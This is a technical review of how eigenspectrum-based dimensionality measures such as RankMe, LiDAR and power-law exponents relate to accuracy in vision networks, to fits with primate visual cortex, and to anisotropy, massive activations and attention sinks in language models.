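| data2vec | 60.4% | τ = 0.22, 48.7% | τ = 0.28, 51.5% | τ = 0.55, 59.4% |
| SimCLR | 59.1% | τ = 0.50, 56.5% | τ = 0.58, 57.8% | τ = 0.82, 58.9% |
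| VICReg, after 100 epochs | – | τ = 0.21 | τ = 0.38 | τ = 0.81 |

LiDAR had the highest correlation in every row except the random search. In the random search, RankMe on transformed images had a τ of 0.90, but choosing a network by this score gave one 15.6 points worse than the best. Finding the best network is what matters in practice, and a score can order most pairs correctly by ranking bad networks low without ranking the best one first.

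A likely reason is that the effective rank of an I-JEPA network rises quickly early in training and then falls, and accuracy is best far from the peak. If the candidates include checkpoints saved during training, the one with the highest rank may have learned very little. LiDAR starts low and rises more steadily. In VICReg, RankMe's τ fell from 0.45 after 20 epochs to 0.21 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

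LiDAR still depends on choices that are hard to make without labels. I-JEPA has a student and a teacher encoder, and the results above use the student. The student gave better results in the grid search, but in the random search, LiDAR selected a network with 66.9% accuracy when computed on the teacher and 61.2% when computed on the student. For VICReg, LiDAR works well on the encoder's outputs but much worse on the embeddings, where its correlation with accuracy can be negative. Thilak and colleagues could see which version worked better because they had ImageNet labels.

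They also tested the scores on five other image datasets, including satellite photographs, and report that LiDAR did as well as RankMe or better. But they compared only networks trained with the same method, because LiDAR depends on how a method transforms its images. A LiDAR of 300 for SimCLR and 400 for I-JEPA measure separation under different transformations, so the two scores don't show which network is better.

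### A test on 260 vision networks

People who download pretrained networks usually need to compare different methods and architectures. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tests α, RankMe and several other scores for this purpose on 260 networks. Of these, 209 learned from labels, but the set also includes recent self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and Web-SSL. The study computes every score on the encoder's output, since public releases rarely include the projector, and compares each score with a linear classifier's accuracy on six datasets.

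α did badly. If exponents near 1 were best, accuracy should fall as the distance |α − 1| grows, giving a negative correlation. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted α over ranks from 10 to 90% of the number of units and found the opposite on all three datasets with a statistically significant result. The correlations were 0.25 on ImageNet, 0.32 on Flowers-102 and 0.30 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They then tried four other fit windows. None of the 30 combinations of window and dataset gave a significant negative correlation.

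The result for exponents below 1 also contradicts the 2022 finding. Among networks in this range, accuracy fell as α rose towards 1, with correlations of −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places-365, a dataset of scenes. Ghosh and colleagues had found positive correlations in this range, but they compared layers at different depths. Arputharaj and colleagues compared only final layers, which removes the effect of depth within a network.

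The correlation between α and accuracy still depends on the fit window. On Flowers-102, it was 0.32 with the original window and −0.29 when the window ended at half the number of units. Many of the spectra also have a long, fairly flat stretch followed by a sharp drop, so no single slope describes them well.

RankMe did better, but mainly within architecture families. The next table gives rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100, with brackets around values that aren't statistically significant. The last column is for intrinsic dimension, which Arputharaj and colleagues estimate from distances between neighbouring points.

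| Networks | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 260 | 0.24 | (−0.14) | −0.60 |
| 52 ConvNeXts | 0.82 | (0.27) | −0.81 |
| 63 RegNets | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| 64 ResNets | 0.84 | (−0.42) | (−0.06) |
| 55 vision transformers | 0.60 | (0.11) | −0.56 |
| 32 self-supervised | (0.23) | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| 209 supervised | 0.30 | −0.36 | −0.56 |

ConvNeXts and RegNets are families of convolutional networks. Within the four families, RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. When all the networks were pooled, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.46. Architectures differ in their typical rank for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so pooling them hides most of the relationship. A user can't simply apply a RankMe threshold from ResNets to transformers.

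Even the strong correlations within families may have little to do with eigenvalue decay. Larger networks in a family tend to have wider final layers, which allow a higher effective rank, and they also tend to be more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the layer's width, the correlation for RegNets fell from 0.90 to −0.54. If width explains most of RankMe's success, a user could get much the same ranking from the layer widths listed in the models' descriptions.

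However, dividing effective rank by width can overcorrect, because effective rank can grow more slowly than width even when the exponent stays the same, as in the earlier example of a 1/n spectrum with ten times as many eigenvalues. A fairer test would compare networks of equal width or control for width statistically.

RankMe was also unreliable among the 32 self-supervised networks, where it correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of the six datasets. This is evidence against using RankMe to choose from a public collection of self-supervised encoders. It doesn't contradict the original results of Garrido and colleagues, who computed RankMe on embeddings and compared runs of one method.

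NE-Sum, a simpler measure from He and Ozay, did better in this group. It is the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest one, a ratio called r₀ in the theory of benign overfitting. For self-supervised networks, it correlated positively with accuracy on all six datasets, from 0.37 on EuroSAT to 0.89 on Flowers-102. These figures are uncertain because 32 networks is a small sample. For supervised networks, the correlation was significant on only three datasets, and it was negative on EuroSAT.

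### Low intrinsic dimension and high rank

Intrinsic dimension, the most consistent score in the comparison, doesn't use the eigenspectrum. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position on a possibly curved surface. For each activation vector, the estimator divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio averages about d/(d − 1), which is 2 for d = 2 and 1.05 for d = 20.

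Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, and higher RankMe also tended to go with higher accuracy. These results are compatible because a network can arrange images along a surface that has few dimensions but curves through many directions. Intrinsic dimension measures the dimensions of the surface, while RankMe measures how many directions the activations use. If the 100 cosine units from the earlier circle example all had equal variance, their participation ratio would be 100, but their intrinsic dimension would be 1 because the angle alone would still determine every activation.

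Intrinsic dimension also fails to predict accuracy in some cases. For ResNets, it had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six datasets. Across all networks, the correlation was strongest for object recognition (−0.60 on CIFAR-100 and −0.63 on ImageNet) and weakest for scenes (−0.18) and satellite images (−0.21). After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation for scenes was close to zero.

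Scenes and satellite images, where the results were weaker, differ most from the object recognition that most of the networks were trained for. A label-free score would be especially useful for such tasks because labelled images may be scarce. For self-supervised networks on EuroSAT, intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with accuracy, while RankMe had a correlation of 0.62, its highest for these networks. The best score therefore depends on the task, and choosing it still requires labels.

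The choice of classifier also affects the results. When Arputharaj and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with one that copies the label of the nearest training image, NE-Sum's correlation on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Scores based on distances between images improved even more, as expected for a classifier that uses distances. The correlation for intrinsic dimension changed little.

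The comparison covers only image classification, although researchers also apply effective rank and α to text models. It also leaves out LiDAR, so the evidence for LiDAR on predictive networks such as I-JEPA is still mostly from 2023. Including LiDAR would require using one set of image transformations for all the networks, which would favour those trained with similar transformations. The set would also have to be used for supervised networks, which may never have been trained to separate one image from another.

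## Dimensionality of vision models and their fit to visual cortex

Researchers use scores like RankMe to predict how accurately a network will classify images. Neuroscientists have asked whether dimensionality predicts how well a network models visual cortex. They show the same images to a network and to an animal or person, fit a linear regression from the network's activations to the recorded responses, and test it on held-out images. The network's neural predictivity is the share of response variance that the regression explains on those images. Networks with very different designs often have similar neural predictivity, so researchers want to know what the most predictive networks have in common.

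Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that good models of visual cortex use many dimensions. Many had expected them to use few, since recognizing an object means ignoring details such as its position or the background. Later work has complicated the result, partly because the number of dimensions affects how well regression predicts brain activity from network activations, and vice versa.

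### Layers with more dimensions predict neurons better

Elmoznino and Bonner examined 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s. Some networks had learned from labels, some had learned by self-supervision, and some had random weights. The training images came from ImageNet or from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. For each layer, the researchers averaged each feature map into a single value and computed the participation ratio over 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

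The main recordings came from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of two macaques, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. The data cover 168 recording sites and 3,200 greyscale images, each with one of 64 objects pasted onto a natural scene. Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted the responses better, and the correlation was strong. The correlation also appeared in scans of a human brain region that supports object recognition, taken from four people viewing 810 objects.

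The correlation between dimensionality and fit to visual cortex persisted among layers at the same position in the same architecture, which also have the same number of units. This comparison controls for depth, which could have produced the correlation because deeper layers tend to have more dimensions. The correlation also held among networks trained on the same dataset, and separately among supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks.

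The relationship was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in macaque V1. The V1 stimuli were synthetic textures, which Elmoznino and Bonner suggest may be too simple to need a high-dimensional model. When they fitted a curve with a peak to the data for each area, the participation ratio at the peak rose from V1 to V2 and from V4 to IT.

They also plotted the full eigenspectra. Layers with slower decay predicted IT better, and many of the best layers had decay close to 1/n. They judged this closeness by eye against a reference line, and the comparison doesn't show that even slower decay would reduce predictivity.

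Elmoznino and Bonner also tested, without neural data, whether dimensionality helps a network learn new categories. They took 50 object categories that none of the networks had trained on, averaged a layer's activations over 50 images of each, and assigned new images to the category with the nearest average. Layers with higher dimensionality classified the new images substantially more accurately.

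They explain this geometrically. If the activations for one category evenly fill a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, their projections onto any line through the centre have a standard deviation of 1/√(D + 2), which is 0.5 for D = 2 and 0.1 for D = 98. If the centres of two such categories are 1 apart, the boundary halfway between them is one standard deviation from each centre in two dimensions and five in 98. The activations for real categories don't form perfect balls, but their projections also clustered more tightly around the category centres as the participation ratio rose, at least among layers with the same architecture and depth.

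### Does regression simply reward extra dimensions?

A linear regression can combine a layer's activations in any proportions, so the more independent directions the layer has, the more likely it is that some combination will match a neuron, whatever the directions mean. Elmoznino and Bonner simulated this with a "brain" and "models" that were each a smaller subspace of one large space of image properties. When the models differed widely in dimensionality and overlapped at least moderately with the brain, dimensionality largely determined which models predicted the brain best. Elmoznino and Bonner say this would happen even if the brain's own code were low-dimensional. A high score could therefore mean only that the network represents so many image properties that the brain's are among them.

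Elmoznino and Bonner reply that overfitting can't explain the correlation, because they scored every regression on held-out images. They also reduced each layer to 1,000 principal components before the fit, so all regressions had the same number of predictors.

These controls are useful, but the objection doesn't depend on overfitting. A large set of sine and cosine waves can predict almost any smooth tuning curve, including at angles left out of the fit, without being a model of the neuron. The correlation among untrained networks is also consistent with the objection, since their features are random. The held-out macaque images were also not very new, because there were 50 images of each object and an ordinary random split puts the same objects in the training and test sets.

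Representational similarity analysis offers a better reply because it has no weights to fit. It measures how differently a layer responds to each pair of images, does the same for the brain, and compares the two sets of differences. Unlike in regression, directions that the brain lacks can reduce the match, because they change the differences between images. Elmoznino and Bonner found the same positive relationship with this method, so the flexibility of regression can't be the whole explanation.

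They argue that training usually expands the useful directions, so variance is a reasonable guide to usefulness when the architecture is held fixed. They don't claim that a high participation ratio is enough, since rescaling a layer's directions to equal variance maximizes the ratio without adding any information. However, *Representation Biases* (2026) reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others depending on how complex the features are, how common they are in the data, or where they occur in a sequence. A low-variance direction can therefore still matter to what the network computes.

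### Separating the eigenvalues from the eigenvectors

Regression error depends on a layer's eigenvalues and on how well the neural responses align with its eigenvectors. Canatar and colleagues' formula for this error sums terms W_iE_i, where W_i captures the alignment and E_i the eigenvalues, so the researchers could swap either one between layers. Across 516 layers from 32 networks, the formula closely matched the measured errors, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2.

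They made these swaps between a trained ResNet-50 and one with random weights. The random network's eigenvalues decayed much faster, as expected from Elmoznino and Bonner's account, and it predicted IT worse. Giving it the trained network's eigenvalues barely changed the error, but giving it the trained network's alignment lowered the error considerably with either set of eigenvalues. In this pair, training improved neural predictivity by changing which directions had high variance, and the slower decay contributed little.

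The spectrum matters more in some other cases. When Canatar and colleagues combined early and late layers of all 32 networks, the eigenvalues of early layers lowered the error for V1 regardless of the alignment. For IT, the improvement came from the alignment of late layers.

The total error also doesn't show how the error is distributed across directions. Canatar and colleagues write it as R√D, where D is the participation ratio of the terms W_iE_i and R measures their overall size. A total error of 0.5 gives R = 0.5 and D = 1 if it comes from one direction, or R = 0.05 and D = 100 if it comes equally from 100 directions. In V2, V4 and IT, training lowered R but raised D, so the remaining error was smaller but spread over more directions. D describes the errors and can change independently of the layer's own participation ratio.

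### Pooling changes the answer

Canatar and colleagues also tested for Elmoznino and Bonner's correlation. Using flattened activations, they found no strong relationship between participation ratio and prediction error in any area. When they first pooled the feature maps, as Elmoznino and Bonner had, they found a relatively strong relationship in IT.

A layer's participation ratio depends on whether its feature maps are flattened or pooled. Suppose a layer has one feature map with 56 × 56 positions, and the activations at all the positions vary independently with equal variance. Its participation ratio is 3,136 when flattened and 1 when pooled. The flattened ratio reflects both the variety of features and the variety of places where they occur, and Elmoznino and Bonner argue that only the variety of features should matter here. They also found a weaker relationship without pooling.

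Regressions on pooled activations generally had higher errors, so position evidently helps to predict neural responses. But the correlation in IT doesn't depend on using these less accurate regressions. Canatar and colleagues also found it when they used pooling only to measure dimensionality and took the neural scores from Brain-Score, a standard benchmark that doesn't pool.

The number of dimensions measured also depends on the images used. Early layers had slower eigenvalue decay than late ones for the texture images from the V1 and V2 experiments, but the reverse was true for the object images used with V4 and IT. Elmoznino and Bonner counted dimensions on ImageNet photographs throughout, so their ratios may have been a poor measure of how the layers represented the textures in the V1 experiment. This could be another reason they found no relationship in that experiment.

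The ranking of layers can depend on the number of training images. Of the ResNet-18 layers plotted, one late layer had the lowest error in predicting IT responses when there were few images and the highest when there were many. Learning curves for linear readouts can cross in this way because directions with small eigenvalues only become useful as data accumulates.

### Comparisons across many architectures

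The largest test of dimensionality was part of a model comparison by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. An earlier version, *Large-Scale Benchmarking of Diverse Artificial Vision Models*, tested 224 models against human brain scans. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were held constant, as did networks trained with very different objectives. Elmoznino and Bonner report that, in the preprint, trained networks had a higher participation ratio than untrained networks of the same architecture. But among the trained networks, the ratio didn't correlate with neural predictivity.

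Elmoznino and Bonner say this is to be expected when a comparison mixes architectures and types of normalization, because both can change the spectrum without changing what a network has learned. The same problem affected α in robust networks and RankMe across architecture families. Elmoznino and Bonner also point out that the preprint didn't pool activations before computing the ratio.

Another likely reason is that the comparison used only the best layer of each network. If most of these layers predict brain responses almost equally well, there is little variation for any measure to explain. Elmoznino and Bonner's 568 layers include early layers, untrained networks and networks trained only on indoor scenes, so their scores vary much more. Dimensionality may therefore help separate poor layers from good ones in a ResNet but be useless for choosing between two modern networks.

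Conwell and colleagues suggest more broadly, in line with the regression objection, that the usual methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible. Many of their networks achieved similarly high predictivity despite clear differences in their representations. The participation ratio could also correlate with neural predictivity without causing it, if better training raises both. Comparisons with untrained networks suggest that better training raises the ratio, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that vision models that generalize better tend to resemble both one another and the human brain more closely.

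Other researchers have asked which dimensions matter rather than how many there are. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that recur in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that the structure networks share aligns more closely with human visual cortex than the structure specific to one network.

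The ten-dimension result and the benefit from high dimensionality, both from studies Bonner coauthored, could be compatible. A network could need few dimensions to reproduce the main structure of the brain's responses and many more to predict the rest. Pairwise distances depend mostly on the directions with the most variance, so a similarity score can change little when hundreds of low-variance directions are removed. A regression can amplify those low-variance directions to predict the details of individual neurons.

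### Predicting the network from the neurons

All of these scores measure how well a network predicts the brain's responses. Reverse predictivity fits the regression the other way and measures how well neurons predict each unit of the network. Muzellec and Kar introduced the measure in 2026 and found that networks predict neurons much better than neurons predict networks. Surplus dimensions that help a network in the usual test can lower its reverse predictivity, because the neurons have to predict those dimensions too.

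Kostousov and colleagues tested whether changing the spectrum would narrow the gap. They trained ResNet-50s with SimCLR and applied Gerum and colleagues' penalty to one late layer, with target exponents higher than the unpenalized network's. They then compared this layer with the same macaque IT recordings used by Elmoznino and Bonner, and by Canatar and colleagues.

Reverse predictivity rose with α. With the strongest penalty, neurons explained 29% of the variance of the network's units when α was between 1.2 and 1.6, compared with 12% in the unpenalized network. The layer's participation ratio fell. Reverse predictivity kept improving above α = 1, so matching the exponent reported for mouse cortex wasn't the best choice here.

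Forward predictivity, from network to neurons, fell by an amount that Kostousov and colleagues call modest. Their other figures suggest a larger loss. They combine forward predictivity F and reverse predictivity R in the score

2FR / (F + R),

which rose from about 20% to 31%. With R = 12%, a score of 20% requires F to be about 60%. With R = 29%, a score of 31% requires it to be about 33%. The estimate of 60% is very sensitive to rounding and could be as low as 44%, and each published value summarizes several networks. But even a fall from 44% to 33% would mean losing a quarter of the forward predictivity.

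Forward predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the exponent the network reached, so the penalty may have damaged the features in ways that have little to do with the spectrum. The gain in reverse predictivity is harder to explain as a side effect, because it appeared only when the penalty raised α. Penalized networks that ended up with an exponent similar to the unpenalized network's had reverse predictivity below the unpenalized network's 12%.

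This is a small experiment. The networks trained on 80,000 images, about a sixteenth of ImageNet, and the results cover one training method, one layer and one set of recordings. The penalty's fit window covers only ranks 5 to 15, which leaves the tail of the spectrum untested.

### How both results can hold

Suppose the recorded neural responses vary equally along 100 directions, the network's activations vary equally along D directions, and the two have S directions in common. With unlimited data and no noise, a linear regression from the network to the neurons explains S/100 of the variance, and the reverse regression explains S/D. The table compares a network with 400 directions to two versions of it, each reduced to 100 directions in a different way.

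| Network | Directions, D | Shared, S | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 60 | 60% | 15% |
| Reduced, keeping most shared directions | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Reduced at random | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15% |

The original network predicts the neurons best, but the neurons can't predict most of what it represents. Selective reduction makes the network worse at predicting the neurons but much easier to predict from them. The two results don't contradict each other, because Elmoznino and Bonner measured the forward score (network to neurons), while Kostousov and colleagues mainly improved the reverse score (neurons to network).

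Random reduction leaves the reverse score at 15%, because the network loses directions it shares with the neurons as fast as those it doesn't. To become more predictable from neurons, a network therefore has to lose mostly directions that the neurons lack. A penalty that concentrates variance in the leading directions could have this effect if networks and brains tend to share those directions, which would fit Chen and Bonner's result. Kostousov and colleagues did find the largest gains among the fifth of units that neurons already predicted best. In networks with the highest exponents, neurons explained 45% of the variance of these units, and the units explained 37% of the variance of the neurons.

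The experiment gives less support to the idea that high dimensionality causes good forward predictivity. At a fixed penalty strength, the networks differed in α and participation ratio, but their forward predictivity varied comparatively little. If extra dimensions were the main reason some layers predict IT well, we would expect forward predictivity to decline more clearly. The penalty may have removed mostly dimensions that the regression wasn't using. Elmoznino and Bonner's pooled participation ratio may also have fallen less than the flattened one that Kostousov and colleagues report.

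A low reverse score also doesn't prove that the brain lacks a network's extra directions. Responses from 168 sites span at most 168 directions, and Kostousov and colleagues used only the sites that responded reliably. The rest of IT contains far more neurons, some of which may represent directions that these sites don't.

Estimates of the dimensionality of human visual cortex are also inconclusive. In brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes, *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* finds power-law exponents close to 1 in most areas examined, and an effective rank that rises from early to late areas (a correlation of 0.69). Some later areas don't follow a power law. The exponents may be too low, since they come from cvPCA, and Gauthaman and colleagues found much faster decay in human scans.

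*Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that linear dimensionality rises from early to late areas in people. Most networks show a similar rise across layers, but only after pooling. Nonlinear dimensionality, which allows for curved surfaces, also rises in the brain but collapses in the later layers of networks.

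## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector for each token, called its hidden state. The hidden states of many tokens have an eigenspectrum, as a vision model's activations over many images do. In many language models, a few hidden-state values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, sometimes on only one token. These values can reduce the participation ratio from thousands to about 2 without changing the other directions. An effective rank computed on raw hidden states may therefore reflect little besides these values.

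### Random words with similar vectors

The problem first showed up in cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions (isotropy), random pairs would have an average cosine of 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in three early language models. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo were also anisotropic in all their hidden layers. This makes raw cosines hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of one word is high if random words average 0, but low if they average 0.99.

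Older word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context, have a milder version of the problem. As *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) summarizes, these vectors share a large mean, and most of the variance left after subtracting it lies in about eight dimensions. Mu and Viswanath, in *All-but-the-Top* (2017), therefore subtracted the mean and removed the top few principal components, roughly 1% of the total. The reasoning, explained in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), is that the top components mostly encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

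### A large mean and a large variance

The mean and the top components are separate problems, as a small example shows. Suppose hidden states have 768 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We then change one coordinate, either by fixing it at 100 for every token or by keeping its mean at 0 and raising its standard deviation to 100.

| Changed coordinate | Average cosine | Participation ratio, not centred | Participation ratio, centred |
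|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 768 | 768 |
| Constant at 100 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 767 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 100 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

With the constant coordinate, the dot product of two random vectors is about 100² = 10,000. Each vector has a squared length of about 10,767, so their cosine is about 0.93. Centring removes the constant coordinate and returns the average cosine to 0.

When one coordinate has very high variance, most cosines are far from 0, but the positive and negative ones cancel. Their average is therefore near 0 and doesn't show that this coordinate determines which tokens look similar. Centring doesn't fix this, but standardizing does, because it also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

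### How few coordinates dominate

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate's contribution to the average is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. In each model's two most anisotropic layers, three of the 768 coordinates contributed between 81% and 99.7% of the average cosine similarity, compared with 8% and 30% in two sets of older word vectors. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084.

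Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these coordinates also determine which pairs look similar by removing them and correlating the new cosine similarities with the old ones. With one coordinate removed from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed.

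Postprocessing confirmed that real outlier dimensions can have both a large mean and a large variance. Standardizing the vectors made them agree better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer of every model. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have very high variance. Earlier work had concluded that the last layers lose general information about word meaning. After standardization, the last layers did about as well as the middle layers, so the outlier dimensions had been masking this information.

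These dimensions mattered much less to the models' predictions than to cosine similarity. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words. Their values were also strongly associated with full stops and with the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

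### Proposed causes of anisotropy

One explanation attributes anisotropy to the effect of the softmax loss on rare tokens. A language model scores each next token j by the dot product of the last hidden state h with an output vector w_j, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities p_j. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_j is (p_j − y_j)h, where y_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each training step therefore moves the vector of every wrong token slightly in the direction −h. A rare token is almost always wrong, so its vector drifts away from the average hidden state. Many models also use these vectors as input embeddings, so the drift can affect the hidden states too.

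*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this explanation on models that read and predict single characters or bytes, where rare tokens should matter much less. These models were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. Many transformers trained on speech were too, and every layer of every speech model tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2.

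The evidence on word frequency is also mixed. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) finds that frequency is clearly visible in the top two components of BERT and XLNet, but finds no equally clear pattern in GPT-2, which is more anisotropic.

Godey and colleagues suggest attention as the cause instead. The model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens to decide how much information to take from each. Sharp attention, which focuses on a few tokens, requires large dot products between queries and keys. When they added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block, attention became sharper. In BERT models saved at different stages of training, average queries and keys drifted in similar or opposite directions while attention sharpened. Training may therefore create a shared mean because a shared mean makes sharp attention easier,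 but the experiments don't establish which comes first.

Attention can't be the only cause of anisotropy, because the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent network without attention layers, are also anisotropic. Attention doesn't always produce anisotropy, since two of the vision transformers in Godey and colleagues' comparison were close to isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the larger Pythia language models, which have ordinary transformer layers and an ordinary training loss, were also close to isotropic. Calling anisotropy "inherent" is therefore too strong, although *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* still uses that word and examines Pythia among other models.

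None of this explains why the outliers lie on single coordinates rather than along arbitrary directions. Normalization layers are one possible cause because they multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and Timkey and van Schijndel cite work that attributes much of the problem to these factors. The Adam optimizer is another because it scales each coordinate's update by that coordinate's past gradients. Both depend on the choice of coordinate axes, unlike plain gradient descent on a network without such layers, but this doesn't show how much each contributes to the outliers.

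### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme kind of outlier. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is above 2,000 while the median magnitude is about 0.2. The paper calls an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them in a hidden state, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. These activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

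A massive activation is large on a few tokens, whereas earlier work on compressing language models had found "outlier features", coordinates that are fairly large on many tokens. Sun and colleagues identified 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates contained a massive activation.

The massive activations hardly vary with the text, but the model's predictions depend heavily on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, and the model could no longer predict text. When they replaced the activations with their average values, accuracy was 68.9%. The massive activations therefore act as constants that later layers use. This needn't conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that outlier coordinates hardly affect predictions, because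 they removed coordinates near the end of the network, where few or no layers remain to use them.

Later layers use these constants mainly in attention. The weights that a token assigns to itself and earlier tokens must sum to 1, even if an attention head has no useful information to contribute. Many heads place most of this weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's key vector is short but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so it still gets a high score. Its value vector, the information it passes on, is also short. In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens with massive activations add almost the same vector to the attention output at every position, much like a constant bias.

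The first token is a convenient place for such a constant because it can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that attention therefore applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger massive activations when they come first. Researchers are still investigating exactly what causes these activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one coordinate of the input to one feed-forward block acts as a switch, and that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models.

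### One token can collapse the spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive activation forces most of the spectrum into one direction. Let X be the matrix of hidden states for one prompt, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first row and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest singular value σ₁ then satisfies

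σ₁² ≥ M + aR,

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows align with the first. The proof takes one step, because σ₁² is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, and choosing v along the first row already gives M + aR.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first row is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. Even if all the other rows are perpendicular to it (a = 0), the first direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the sum of squared singular values, and the entropy-based rank computed from these squares is at most 1.02.

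Centring doesn't solve this problem, because the value is constant across prompts but not across tokens. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each prompt has 4,096 tokens. Without outliers, the participation ratio is 4,096. If one coordinate of the first token is set to 2,000 in every prompt, only one value in almost 17 million changes, but after centring it accounts for 73% of the variance, and the participation ratio falls to 1.9.

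The average cosine between random tokens stays near 0 in this example because few pairs include the first token. A model can therefore look isotropic by cosine similarity but nearly one-dimensional by participation ratio. This may explain why Machina and Mercer found the larger Pythia models nearly isotropic, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and low-entropy middle layers in Pythia models of several sizes.

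Measurements agree with the theorem. In six models, the layer-to-layer change in the length of the first token's activation vector correlated at −0.9 with the change in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prevented the massive activation from forming in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token. Entropy in the following layers then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, sinks remained even though the spectrum was no longer compressed.

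The pattern also appears outside text. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in Evo, a model trained on DNA, the singular values become concentrated at the same layer where massive activations appear.

### Models trained without massive activations

If massive activations exist to supply a constant, a model that gets the constant another way shouldn't need them. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with one extra learned key and value in every attention head. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations, while a GPT-2 with an extra token at the start of every text still developed them.

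The extra value vector seems to matter. OpenAI's GPT OSS models give each head a learned score that absorbs attention, but no matching value vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations in these models, and suggest that these activations provide the missing constant.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. When a head's output isn't useful, this gate can shrink it almost to zero, so the head doesn't need a sink. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% on average, and such gates can also reduce massive activations. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76, so good language models don't need sinks of the usual strength.

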